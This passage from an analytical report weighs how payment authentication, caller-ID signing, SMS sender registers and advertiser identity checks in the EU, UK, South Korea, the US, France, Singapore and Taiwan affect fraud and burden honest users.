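The EU's Payment Services Regulation would provide a narrower remedy, giving refund rights to customers deceived by criminals posing as their own bank, as in the fake-adviser case. The European Parliament has yet to hold its final vote on the regulation, and because the measures will apply in stages, the new rights are unlikely to take effect before mid-2028.

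Until then, a deceived customer's chance of reimbursement depends on national practice and on arguments about whether the payment was authorised. France has gone further than PSD2's wording requires. Under the Observatoire's 2023 recommendations, a bank has one business day after a customer disputes an authenticated payment to examine the device, the authentication method and the circumstances, including any manipulation the customer describes. It should refund the customer at once if it doubts that the customer consented, but may refuse if it has enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent.

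In Britain, impersonation of banks and police together caused just under 10 per cent of authorised fraud losses in 2025, so a remedy limited to bank impersonation, like the EU's, would have covered less than that. The share is probably higher in France, where the fake bank adviser is the most common recorded form of deception fraud, but French payment statistics do not count investment scams. Under the EU regulation, victims of investment scams who authenticated the payment themselves would still bear the loss.

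## What the checks cost honest payers: checkout data, surveys and case reports

Honest customers bear much of the burden of the checks, regardless of who covers fraud losses. They wait for codes, lose purchases when a banking app fails, and sometimes cannot pay because they lack the right phone. Shoppers who give up at the checkout leave hardly any record, whereas victims report fraud and banks book the losses. Many of the firms that count these shoppers sell services that promise to win them back.

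### Who has measured failed payments

| Who produced the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An Italian bank | Online purchases not completed because of SCA problems, first half of 2021 | 22% |
| Forter, a fraud-prevention company | Payments that Forter rated safe, that a bank then challenged, and that failed, June 2026 | About 17% |
| Forter | Typical fall in completed purchases where shops run 3-D Secure badly | 2 to 3.5% |
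| 451 Research and the payment company Stripe | Forecast, made in 2019, of business lost in the first year of SCA | €57 billion, or about 10% of online sales |

Cologgi reports the Italian bank's figure in a footnote. Italian banks were still moving their customers to SCA in early 2021, so the figure describes a bad half-year. It is also unclear whether the 22 per cent is a share of all online purchases or only of those for which the bank asked for SCA. The second is more likely. SCA covered 39 per cent of the value of remote card and e-money payments in Italy at the time, so if this bank was typical and counted all online purchases, about two in five of the purchases it checked must have failed. Cologgi also cites a 2017 study by Ardizzi, which found that tighter security significantly reduced online card spending.

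The most detailed figures are in Forter's *PSD2* (2026), which covers about 723,000 payments that Forter's software had rated safe and for which the buyers' banks then asked for authentication. The share that failed or that the buyer abandoned was 6.9 per cent in Britain, 16.2 in France, 20.0 in Spain, 21.8 in Italy, 24.5 in Germany and 25.5 in Austria. The failure rate was 7 to 12 percentage points higher on phones than on computers. Forter blames the German and Italian rates partly on older banks that send the buyer from the shop's checkout to a bank web page designed for desktop computers. British banks had longer to prepare and built checks that open the banking app directly. The British and EU rules are nearly the same, so how banks carry out the check probably accounts for a good part of the failure rate.

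Forter sells software that decides which payments need a check, and its method tends to give a high estimate of how many honest customers are lost to checks. It relies on its own software to identify honest customers, so if the software mistakes a thief for one and a bank then stops the payment, the thief counts as a lost customer. It also counts each payment separately, so a buyer whose payment fails still adds a failure after trying again with another card.

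Among all authentication failures in Forter's network, 27.8 per cent came from banks refusing a request to skip SCA and 15.6 per cent from banks rejecting the payment. Buyers giving up accounted for 12.6 per cent and technical faults for 11.5 per cent. Forter gives no cause for the remaining third. If the same split applied to the payments Forter rated safe, giving up and technical faults together would account for the loss of about 4 per cent of challenged payments, rather than the full 17 per cent.

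One of Forter's success stories gives a better idea of the cost. A clothing retailer raised the share of its payments that were exempt from SCA from 2.5 to 93 per cent, and completed purchases rose by 1.7 per cent. The gain was small even though Forter presumably chose a flattering case. Banks may already have been approving many of the newly exempt payments without challenging the buyer, which would also explain how one in six challenged payments can fail while only one in fifty or sixty of all payments is lost.

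The larger figures are weaker evidence. The €57 billion is a forecast from before the rule took effect, although Forter's summary presents it as losses "attributed to SCA friction". Forter also quotes an estimate by Javelin, a research firm, that shops lose 13 times as much revenue to friction and wrongly refused payments as to fraud. Fraud filters refused payments long before SCA, so the estimate does not isolate the cost of authentication. It also compares lost revenue with fraud losses, but a shop with a 20% margin loses 20 cents of profit when a €1 sale fails. At that margin, the ratio would fall from 13 to about 2.6.

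### A shop's break-even point

Suppose a shop sells €6 million online a year and loses 0.2 per cent of that, or €12,000, to fraud. SCA prevents 60 per cent of the fraud, saving the shop €7,200. The shop's margin is 20 per cent, and half of the buyers whose payments fail come back and buy later.

If 1 per cent of honest payments fail, €60,000 of sales fail, €30,000 never return, and the shop loses €6,000 of margin. At 1.2 per cent it loses €7,200, exactly what SCA saves. Above that, the check costs the shop more than it saves. In general, the break-even failure rate is

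f = s · r / (m · (1 − b))

where r is the fraud rate without the check, s is the share of fraud that the check stops, m is the margin, and b is the share of failed buyers who return.

The result depends heavily on every input. The assumption that SCA stops 60 per cent of the fraud matches Cologgi's estimate for cards, which the Italian data cannot support. If SCA stopped only 30 per cent, the break-even rate would be 0.6 per cent. But the buyer's bank generally bears the loss on a payment it has authenticated, so the shop might shed the whole €12,000 and tolerate failures of up to 2 per cent. The example also assumes that the shop loses the full price of a fraudulent order, when it may lose only the cost of the goods.

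Whether a real shop breaks even depends on what share of its customers the banks challenge. If one in six challenged payments fails, the shop in the example breaks even when banks challenge about 7 per cent of its honest customers. That share rises to 17 per cent at Forter's British failure rate and falls below 5 per cent at the Austrian rate. Challenging so few people would stop 60 per cent of fraud only if banks were good at picking out the risky payments.

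### Why society loses less than the shop

A customer who cannot pay for a coat at one shop often buys one elsewhere. Suppose 2 per cent of payments in the example fail, and the shop permanently loses €60,000 of sales and €12,000 of margin. If customers spend four fifths of the €60,000 at other shops with the same margin, those shops gain €9,600, and shops as a whole lose €2,400. Buyers also lose from purchases that are never made, but the total loss to shops and buyers is likely to be well below the first shop's. SCA may therefore benefit society even though it leaves the shop €4,800 worse off.

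By the same reasoning, some of the benefit should not be counted, because when the liability shift moves a fraud loss from the shop to the bank, the shop gains but society does not.

The shop's calculation also leaves out the time of customers who pass the check. If the average payment is €60, the shop takes 100,000 payments a year. A 30-second check on every payment would take buyers about 830 hours, worth €10,000 at €12 an hour, which is more than the value of the fraud it prevents. If banks challenged one buyer in five, the cost would be €2,000. Most of the social cost of a reliable check may therefore fall on people who complete it without trouble, whom checkout statistics count as successes.

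### People who cannot complete the check

A 2 per cent failure rate could mean that everyone fails once in fifty purchases, or that one customer in fifty fails every time. The shop's revenue is the same either way, but the first is a small annoyance for most people, while the second shuts a small group out of online payment. Going to another shop doesn't help that group, because the problem is in their own phone or their bank's records. Forter counts payments rather than following customers, so its figures cannot distinguish the two cases.

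Some of the obstacles Forter lists are lasting. A one-time code may go to a number the customer no longer uses, or a family may share a card while the bank's request goes to one person's phone. Customers who have no smartphone or cannot see the approval screen may never reach the challenge, in which case failure rates don't include them. The harm of excluding them is therefore additional to the abandonment figures.

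The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the Payment Services Regulation would require banks to offer every customer a suitable way to pass SCA, including older and disabled people and those with few digital skills, and would forbid banks from making SCA depend on owning a smartphone. Alternatives to a smartphone, such as a card reader or a code by landline, cost money and can be easier to attack, so the design should take into account how many people need them.

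Relaxing a check does not help everyone either. According to the law firm Linklaters, one option the FCA considered for raising contactless card limits would have required firms to weigh whether financially vulnerable or digitally excluded customers did better with lower or higher limits. A higher limit helps someone who struggles to remember a PIN, but it may hurt someone whose carer borrows the card without asking.

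### Exemptions and their fraud ceilings

The EU reduces friction mainly by exempting some payments from SCA. Under the technical standards, a bank may skip SCA for a remote payment of up to €30, until the customer has spent €100 or made five such payments since the last check. For contactless payments, the limits are €50 per payment, and €150 or five payments in a row. Customers can pass SCA once to put a payee on a trusted list, then pay that payee without further checks. Other exemptions cover repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, fares and parking fees at unattended machines, transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank, and secure corporate payment systems.

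The exemption for low-risk payments, known as transaction risk analysis, is the one most used for remote card payments. Whether a payment provider can use it depends on the provider's fraud rate. The technical standards set these ceilings on that rate, in basis points.

| Largest payment that may skip SCA | Provider's maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Provider's maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
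|---|---|---|
| €100 | 13 | 1.5 |
| €250 | 6 | 1 |
| €500 | 1 | 0.5 |

The provider calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraud on its remote payments of one type by the total value of those payments. A bank with €1 billion of remote card payments and €500,000 of fraud has a rate of 5 basis points. It may exempt a €240 purchase that its analysis rates as low-risk, but not a €300 one. If its rate stays above the ceiling for a payment band for two quarters in a row, it must stop exempting payments in that band until the rate comes back down. The average rate for remote card payments in the EEA was 9.1 basis points in 2024, so a provider with that rate could exempt payments only up to €100.

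The ceilings give banks and shops' payment providers a reason to keep fraud down, because a low rate lets them offer smoother checkouts. But the ceilings do not limit fraud on the exempted payments. Suppose a bank authenticates 70 per cent of its card payments, with a fraud rate of 3 basis points, and exempts the rest, with a rate of 9. Its overall rate is 4.8, under the ceiling of 6, although the exempted payments have three times the fraud rate of the others.

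### Are exempted payments safe?

Cologgi's finding that exempted payments were no riskier than payments with SCA depends on the flawed comparison of elasticities. Exempted payments made up 3 per cent of Italian remote card spending without SCA in late 2019 and 24 per cent at the end of 2021.

The EBA and ECB suggest the opposite. They found that most kinds of exempted remote card payment had a higher fraud rate than the 3.3 basis points for card payments as a whole in 2024, and that fraudsters may be targeting commonly used exemptions. The table gives their rates for the second half of 2024. The last column applies the shop's break-even formula to each rate, with the same assumptions as the example.

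| Reason for skipping SCA on a remote card payment | Fraud rate, basis points | Honest failures at which a check would stop paying for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 2 | 0.1% |
| Secure corporate system | 2 | 0.1% |
| Low risk after analysis | 8 | 0.5% |
| Low value | 11 | 0.7% |
| Charged by the shop under a standing agreement | 12 | 0.7% |
| Recurring payment | 13 | 0.8% |
| Other, including payments classed as outside the rule | 16 | 1.0% |

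The EBA and ECB's benchmark of 3.3 basis points is misleading here because it includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. Compared with the average of 9.1 for remote card payments, the fraud rate is slightly lower under the low-risk exemption and slightly higher under the low-value one. The low-risk result is still disappointing, because somebody analysed those payments and judged them safe. French banks seem to do better. In 2025 their fraud rate was 5.6 basis points on lawfully exempt online payments, compared with 8.3 on authenticated ones.

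These rates describe payments made without a check, so they belong in the formula. If the example's assumptions are roughly right, a check on low-risk payments would be worthwhile for shops only if it turned away fewer than one honest buyer in 200. By the same formula, a check on the French online payments that broke the rule in 2025, which had a fraud rate of 53 basis points, would be worthwhile as long as fewer than about 3 per cent of honest buyers failed it. The case for exemptions therefore depends on whether a check would cost more than the fraud it would prevent, not on whether exempted payments are safer than authenticated ones.

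Contactless payments are the most common exemption in shops and also the safest. They made up about 79 per cent of in-store card payments without SCA in 2024, by number, and their fraud rate rounds to zero in five of the six half-years that the EBA and ECB cover. Credit transfers to payees on a customer's trusted list have a higher fraud rate than credit transfers overall. One possible reason is that a deceived customer who adds a criminal's account to the list passes SCA once and can then send money repeatedly without another check.

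### Britain's move to outcome-based rules

Britain plans to replace much of its detailed SCA rulebook with requirements about results. The government's Future of Payments Review recommended this in 2023, arguing that it would "increase convenience for consumers and reduce basket abandonment" (quoted by Ravelin, which sells fraud-detection software to shops). In HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the government accepts that the technical standards reduced fraud but says they brought "burdensome frictions". It has committed to revoking the SCA regulations so that the FCA can write its own rules. The FCA and UK Payment Systems Regulator expect to carry some existing requirements over into FCA rules and guidance. Firms had until 6 October 2026 to respond to the consultation, according to Linklaters (2026).

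Contactless cards provide an early trial of looser limits. From October 2021 the limit was £100 a payment, and customers had to enter a PIN after £300 or five taps. Both limits ended on 19 March 2026, under the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). Banks with strong fraud controls may now choose their own limit. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the FCA would treat a significant rise in fraud as a possible sign that a bank was using the contactless exemption for payments it does not cover. Banks must also consider vulnerable customers and should consider letting people set their own limits.

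Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reported that banks were holding off on any immediate change. Waiting makes sense for a bank that would bear the extra fraud while shops and customers got most of the convenience. Because of the delay, any fraud figures from the first months after March will be of little use for judging higher limits.

Outcome-based rules suit a field where criminals keep changing their methods. The UK's copy of the technical standards, issued by the FCA (2020), already gives this as a reason to leave room for new techniques. But a regulator that judges results needs timely and comparable fraud data, and payment firms often learn of fraud months after it happens. Shops also deal with hundreds of banks, and a shared protocol such as 3-D Secure saves them from handling a different check for each one. If every bank chose its own approach, incompatible checks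 might bring back some of the friction that Britain wants to remove.

### South Korea's compulsory security software

South Korea specified which technology to use, and the burden lasted long after the reasons for choosing it had gone. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) traces the system to the 1990s, when US export restrictions on strong encryption limited web browsers sold abroad to short keys. The Korean government funded its own cipher, SEED, and in 1999 launched an online banking system based on digital certificates from approved authorities. A certificate let a customer sign each transaction with a secret key stored on their computer.

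No browser could handle SEED, so banks supplied extra software built with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. Customers also had to install an anti-virus program, a firewall and a program to prevent spying on their typing. Because of Korea's choice of technology, by 2011 people with a Mac, another browser or a smartphone could not bank online, and smartphone users could not shop online with their phones.

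The certificates were weaker than they looked, because usually only a password protected the secret key. In a government survey of 849 people in 2008, only 1.8 per cent kept the key on a secure device such as a smartcard. Two hackers used programs that record typing to capture passwords, obtained the keys, and stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts despite the digital signatures.

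Kim and colleagues also surveyed 401 volunteers in 2010. Of the 379 who had used Korean online banking, about 69 per cent felt uncomfortable with it always or most of the time. Eighty people had also used a foreign bank's service, and 70 per cent of them preferred the foreign one. The volunteers were interested in the topic, so the percentages may exaggerate discontent in the wider population. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said the main reason was that it felt more secure, and customers like these give a bank little reason to simplify its service.

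The software also outlasted the legal requirement for it. Microsoft began phasing out ActiveX in 2015, and the Korean government tried to remove the legal requirement for programs that depended on it. Yet in 2017, according to *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), much online commerce and many government services still required software that its makers no longer supported. In other cases, security companies rewrote their programs to run permanently in the background and take instructions from web pages. Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, found that 11 of the 17 leading banks still refused logins without such software, although the law no longer required it.

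Yun and colleagues think the cost and difficulty of switching kept it in use. Each bank's website is written around the programs, so removing or even updating one means changing a system that works. Banks also distribute the software themselves, and their copies fall behind the developers' current versions. Nine banks, card companies, insurers and public services were offering versions of one program that dated from between February 2019 and August 2023.

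The team tested the compulsory programs by taking them apart, studying how websites used them, and feeding them malformed data. It found 19 vulnerabilities in seven products. Some let an attacker record what a user typed, even in programs meant to prevent this, and one let an attacker run any code on the user's computer. The underlying problem was that these programs gave web pages access to the rest of the computer, which browsers are built to prevent. North Korean hackers had exploited flaws in this software, and Yun and colleagues cite a count of 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers compromised in 2023.

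In a survey of 400 people, matched to Korean internet users by age and sex, 97 per cent of those who banked online had installed the software, and 59 per cent of all respondents did not understand what it did. The team also examined the computers of 48 volunteers, mostly in their twenties, and found an average of nine such programs on each. Twenty-seven of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier. Neither Korean study compares fraud losses with and without the software, so it may have prevented some thefts. But it also gave attackers a new way into nearly every computer used for banking, which checkout data would not show.

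Repairs were also slow. The researchers reported the flaws in early 2024 and agreed to keep the details private until May 2025. One company blocked only the address the researchers had used in their demonstration, which left its customers open to the same attack from any other address until the team complained again.

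## Identity checks on calls, texts and advertisers: natural experiments outside payments

Customers who approve a payment to a criminal have usually first encountered the criminal through a phone call, a text message or an advertisement. Several governments now require identity checks on these channels too. Phone companies and social networks are supervised less strictly than banks, and they rarely have to report fraud separately for cases with and without the check, as PSD2 requires of European payment firms. Most of the evidence therefore consists of scam counts before and after a rule. Because each rule covers one channel in one country, other channels and countries offer a rough comparison. Economists call such cases natural experiments, because a rule affects one group and not a similar one, although nobody planned it as a test.

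### How American phone companies sign calls

Older phone networks pass on whatever number the caller's equipment supplies, so a criminal can make a bank's number appear on a victim's screen, a practice known as spoofing. The American scheme against it, STIR/SHAKEN, began as an industry framework in 2018. Congress called for its speedy adoption in the TRACED Act of 2019, and phone companies have used it for about five years.

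Suppose a dental clinic in Ohio phones a patient. The clinic's phone company knows the clinic as a customer and gave it its number. The company writes a short record containing the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time and a letter for how much it knows about the caller. It then signs the record with its private key:

T = Sign(K; caller's number, number called, time, level)

The company attaches T to the message that sets up the call. The patient's phone company fetches the certificate for the key, checks the signature and compares the signed numbers with those on the incoming call. If they match, the patient's phone may mark the call as verified. A criminal who copies T cannot use it to call anyone else, much as dynamic linking stops a thief from reusing a payment code for another payee.

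A payer's phone and bank can share a secret key because the payer already has an account there. Thousands of phone companies cannot each share a secret key with every other, so the scheme uses a signature that anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. An industry body, the STI-GA, sets the policy on who may sign. Its report for 2025 (STI-GA, 2026) describes removing and adding many phone companies after orders from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

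The letter in the record is the attestation level. There are three.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer is entitled to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer is entitled to the number |
| C | Neither; it only knows where the call entered its network, for example from abroad |

Even an A-level attestation is little evidence that a caller is honest, because a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way is entitled to use it and can get an A. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) notes that the scheme can warn people that a number may be false but does not tell them who is calling.

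### Gaps in the American scheme

The signature travels in a part of the set-up message that only internet-based phone networks carry. If a call crosses even one older link, the signature is lost, and the receiving company cannot tell the call from one that nobody signed. In 2025 the FCC asked for comments on the scheme's performance. *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, lists eight respondents who raised this problem and five who complained that companies give A-level attestations to calls that do not deserve them.

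A phone company has some reason to give A-level attestations freely. Its customer pays for calls that get through, and a call with a lower level is more likely to arrive with a warning. If the call is fraudulent, the loss falls on a stranger who is usually another company's customer. A shop skips a check when its expected fraud loss, pL, is less than the cost of the check, c. For the company that signs the call, L is close to zero unless a regulator intervenes.

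Nobody has shown how much fraud STIR/SHAKEN prevents. The FCC's first review for Congress, in 2022, concluded that the scheme was effective at authenticating caller numbers but that some companies might be applying it inconsistently or incorrectly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. This is like judging a chip card by whether its chip computes codes correctly rather than by how much fraud it prevents. For the second review, the FCC asked whether it should also assess the effect on illegally spoofed calls, or on all illegal robocalls, according to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The FCC (2025) used an estimate that Americans still received, on average, more than a dozen robocalls (calls that are dialed automatically or play a recording) a month. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations of phone companies, told the FCC that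 illegal robocalls remained persistently high despite wide use of the scheme.

A high robocall count is weak evidence that the scheme failed, because robocalls would probably have increased without it as automated dialling got cheaper. The American rollout also offers no good comparison group. Smaller companies had a later deadline, June 2023, but a call usually passes through several companies, so signed and unsigned networks are never really separate. Comparing fraud on signed and unsigned calls would have the same problem as comparing payments with and without SCA, because criminals choose which route to use.

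In May 2026 the FCC proposed much stricter rules. Phone companies would have to block unsigned calls on internet-based networks at every point along the route and investigate the company that hands them each call, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The proposal would also tighten the conditions for A and B attestations, according to the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2026). In a statement, Commissioner Olivia Trusty (2026) blamed inconsistent use of the scheme for "uneven results" that give scammers room to continue. Blocking would be the largest change, because until now unsigned calls could usually still reach the intended victim.

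### Number authentication in France

France took a stricter approach from the start. Under the Naegelen law against abusive phone selling and spoofing, operators rolled out the mécanisme d'authentification des numéros (MAN) from late 2024. They use digital certificates to authenticate the caller's number and cut off calls that fail the check.

The Banque de France believes that the scheme brought spoofing under control. Its *Des taux de fraude maîtrisés sur l'ensemble des moyens de paiement* (2026) reports that fraudsters then began calling from ordinary French mobile numbers (starting with 06 or 07) or through messaging apps. A call from a genuine mobile number correctly passes the check, just as a deceived customer passes SCA, and a call inside a messaging app never reaches the phone operators' check.

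Deception fraud rose by 37 per cent in the first half of 2025. The half-yearly series, in millions of euros, comes from Banque de France's *Chiffres-clés de l'Observatoire* and uses the same proxy as the annual figures.

| | Card payments with SCA | Online banking transfers | Deception fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 67 | 116 | 182 |
| Second half of 2023 | 75 | 122 | 197 |
| First half of 2024 | 66 | 113 | 179 |
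| Second half of 2024 | 74 | 133 | 206 |
| First half of 2025 | 71 | 174 | 245 |

The full-year total of €516 million implies roughly €271 million in the second half of 2025, so the growth continued after criminals had adjusted.

This does not show that number authentication made things worse or had no effect. Instant transfers became as cheap as ordinary ones in January 2025, a few months after the phone scheme began. Over the year to mid-2025, their value rose by 82 per cent and fraud on them rose by 97 per cent. Growth of that size could easily hide any effect the scheme had in making fake bank advisers less convincing. The Observatoire bases its account of criminals moving to mobile numbers on the methods its members see, and it publishes no count of scams by type of call, so D cannot be calculated.

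The number of fraudulent transfers rose by 107 per cent over the year, while the average amount fell from €3,023 to €2,104. The lower average may reflect a real effect, if fraudsters using unknown mobile numbers can persuade customers to send small sums but not large ones. The average would also fall if instant transfers brought in many small everyday payments, and the published data do not separate the two explanations.

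Making fraudsters slightly less credible need not reduce total fraud. Suppose a fake adviser who shows the bank's own number persuades 3 people in every 1,000, and one who calls from an unknown mobile number persuades 2. Blocking spoofing should then cut losses by a third, but a gang that makes 50 per cent more calls would steal as much as before. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on what each one costs, and software that can hold the conversation would lower that cost considerably.

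### Genuine numbers for hire

Singapore's phone operators blocked over 260 million suspected scam calls in 2025, and more than 1.1 million subscribers have chosen to block all calls from abroad. As false numbers stopped working, criminals obtained genuine ones by paying people to sign up for local SIM cards on their behalf, or by setting up shell companies that did so. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, the police cut off more than 105,000 mobile lines linked to scams in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, although phone companies had already tightened identity checks for new customers.

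The checks correctly identified a real person behind many of these lines, but that person was a "mule" who sold the use of a verified identity. Singapore now limits each subscriber to 10 monthly-contract SIM cards across all operators, and by February 2026 it had barred or restricted 801 SIM mules. Courts can also sentence mules to up to 12 strokes of the cane, a penalty few other governments would adopt. The police were still cutting off lines at nearly the same pace in the first half of 2026.

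Scams that began with a phone call fell by 19 per cent in 2025, less than scams as a whole. But cases of criminals posing as government officials more than doubled, from 1,504 to 3,363, and victims lost S$242.9 million. Most of these criminals reached their victims by phone or WhatsApp. Many first claimed to be from a bank or insurer, then passed the victim to someone posing as a police officer or central bank official.

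### Singapore's register of text-message senders

A text message can show a name instead of a number, so a delivery notice may appear to come from "SingPost". For years senders could use almost any name. Phones group messages by name, so a scammer's text using a bank's name could land in the same thread as the bank's real ones.

Singapore closed this gap with a register of sender names. Organisations register the names they use, and mobile networks block texts from anyone else using those names. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms regulator, ran a pilot in August 2021 and opened the register in March 2022. Registration became compulsory at the end of January 2023. From then on, phones showed unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM", a temporary measure before full blocking. By January 2023, more than 1,200 organisations had registered over 2,600 names, according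 to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023).

The regulator announced an early success, a 64 per cent fall in scams by text between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, and Mobile World Live (2022) and others repeated the figure. But iTnews Asia's *SMSes from non-registered firms to be labelled as "likely scam"* (2023) adds that the share of scam reports involving texts fell only from 10 per cent in 2021 to 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2022.

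The 64 per cent fall in text scams and the drop in their share of all scams from 10 to 8 per cent are consistent only if the last quarter of 2021 was exceptional. Ten per cent of the 23,933 scams in 2021 is an average of about 600 a quarter. Eight per cent of the scams in the second quarter of 2022 is about 540, assuming that the half-year's 13,576 cases divided evenly between quarters. If 540 is 64 per cent below the last quarter of 2021, that quarter must have had about 1,500 text scams, two and a half times the year's quarterly average. IMDA (2022) says that it brought the register forward because of a surge in text scams. Surges tend to subside anyway, so the voluntary register probably caused only part of the 64 per cent fall.

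The later figures are more convincing. The table gives scam cases in Singapore by how criminals made contact. The 2024 figures come from the Singapore Police Force's report for that year.

| Contact method | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message (SMS) | 1,285 | 450 | −65% |
| Messaging apps | 15,145 | 9,355 | −38% |
| Social media | 14,991 | 10,448 | −30% |
| Phone calls | 6,739 | 5,477 | −19% |
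| Online shopping platforms | 5,079 | 3,804 | −25% |
| All scams | 51,501 | 37,308 | −28% |

Texts accounted for 8 per cent of scams in Singapore in mid-2022, 2.5 per cent in 2024 and 1.2 per cent in 2025. No other channel in the table shrank as fast between 2024 and 2025. The register was not the only cause, since operators also filtered around 40 million suspicious texts in 2025.

### Did text scams move to messaging apps?

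A Singaporean official says, in a statement published by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), that scammers turned to social media and messaging apps as the country secured calls and texts. Scam cases on messaging apps rose from 12,368 in 2023 to 15,145 in 2024, and cases on Telegram almost doubled.

Displacement from texts is plausible, but it cannot have been the main reason for the growth of scams on messaging apps, which were already a far larger channel. If texts had kept their 8 per cent share in 2024, there would have been about 4,100 text scams, some 2,800 more than the police recorded. Even if all 2,800 had moved to messaging apps, they would make up less than a fifth of the cases there. Telegram alone gained about 3,100 cases in 2024, more than the total number of text scams in 2021. Job scams and fake investment groups also need long conversations, for which texts were never much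 use.

Displacement is much easier to see where the substitute closely resembles a text. Apple's iMessage and Google Messages send messages over the internet, bypassing the mobile operators' filters, so the register does not cover them. Phones display these messages in the same list as ordinary texts. By November 2025 the police had recorded more than 120 cases in which criminals impersonated SingPost, the postal company, on the two services. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), on 24 November the police gave both companies six days to stop accounts from posing as government agencies and to make an unknown sender's profile name less prominent than the phone number. The ban on false names did not extend to couriers' names.

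According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies Via Apple Imessage* (2026), issued on 5 August, at least 251 people had reported courier scams on iMessage since 24 June, with losses above S$1.2 million. That is about six cases a day, whereas text scams of all kinds averaged little more than one a day in 2025.

The method shows how criminals get around each safeguard in turn. The message comes from a foreign number or an email address and says a parcel could not be delivered. An iPhone disables links from unknown senders until the user replies, so the message asks the recipient to answer "Y" or "1". The link then works and opens a copy of the courier's website, which asks for a small redelivery fee. The criminals then get card details, approvals and one-time codes from victims much as French fraudsters do.

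### Advertiser checks in Taiwan

Anyone with a user account can buy most advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, and opening an account requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. Meta, which owns both, can ban a fraudulent advertiser, but the same person can open another account. Universal advertiser verification requires every advertiser to prove its identity before an advertisement runs. Google began introducing it voluntarily in 2020 and says it has now verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers.

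In 2023, after a wave of fake investment advertisements, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and the regulators grew impatient. In 2024 they extended the duty to all advertisers and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied before the deadline.

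The details come from Reuters (2025), which reviewed internal Meta documents covering four years. Its report gives two very different estimates of the effect. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that the rate of investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96 per cent and the rate of advertisements impersonating someone by 94 per cent. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent.

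The ministry's figure covers a whole programme. Taiwan also scans advertisements on Meta's platforms with its own AI system, runs a portal where citizens report fraud and works with private firms to detect it. Taiwan's fines also give Meta a reason to remove scam advertisements by means other than identity checks. Meta's figure is closer to the effect of the identity check alone.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a fall of around 29 per cent is about what verification can achieve. One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. Suppose this means twice the rate per advertisement, let v be the rate for verified advertisers, and let u be the unverified share of all advertising. The overall rate before the rule is v(1 − u) + 2vu, or v(1 + u). If the rule brings everyone down to v, the reduction is

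u / (1 + u)

In 2024, 45 per cent of Meta's worldwide advertising revenue came from sources it had not verified. Setting u = 0.45 in the formula gives a reduction of 31 per cent. The close match may be luck, because the share in Taiwan may have been different and "twice as much" might not refer to a rate. Even if no advertiser had been verified before, the reduction could not exceed half, because verified advertisers also run scam advertisements and an identity check does not remove those. The rest of Taiwan's fall must have come from its other measures, from fear of the fines or from the way the ministry counts.

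### Scam advertisements that moved abroad

The same documents record displacement more directly than any payment statistics do. An advertiser on Meta usually picks several countries and sets one budget, which the company's software divides among them. Suppose a fraudster budgets $900 a day for Taiwan, Thailand and Brazil, and the software spends $300 in each. If Taiwan then requires verification that the fraudster does not provide, the software stops showing the advertisement there and spends $450 in each of the other two countries.

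In March 2025 Meta staff wrote that revenue from advertisements blocked in Taiwan had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would be too. According to another analysis, advertisers who had to prove their identity in only one country would shift their harm to others. If these advertisers had fixed budgets and audiences elsewhere were equally gullible, D would be 1. The true value of D is unknown. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, but Reuters gives no estimate of how much the extra victims elsewhere lost.

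A card thief who meets a chip terminal has to look for a cash machine or a foreign shop that still reads the stripe. A fraudulent advertiser blocked in one country doesn't have to do anything, or even notice, because the platform's software finds an audience elsewhere. In a test published by the Taipei Times (2025), a reporter tried to place suspicious investment advertisements and found that Taiwan and Singapore were closed to them, while the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil were open.

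Meta says that advertiser verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside measures with more impact. Horwitz and Tham (2025), also writing for Reuters, quote the company as having removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Meta also reports that user reports of scams fell by half in a year, but they may fall because there are fewer scams or because users recognise fewer of them. In the documents, Meta's staff treated identity checks as commonly understood to reduce the risk of scams, and estimated that the company could introduce them in any country within six weeks. The obstacle was the cost, which was about $2 billion to implement the checks worldwide and up to 4.8 per cent of revenue in lost advertising. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the lost advertising would be as much as $7.9 billion a year.

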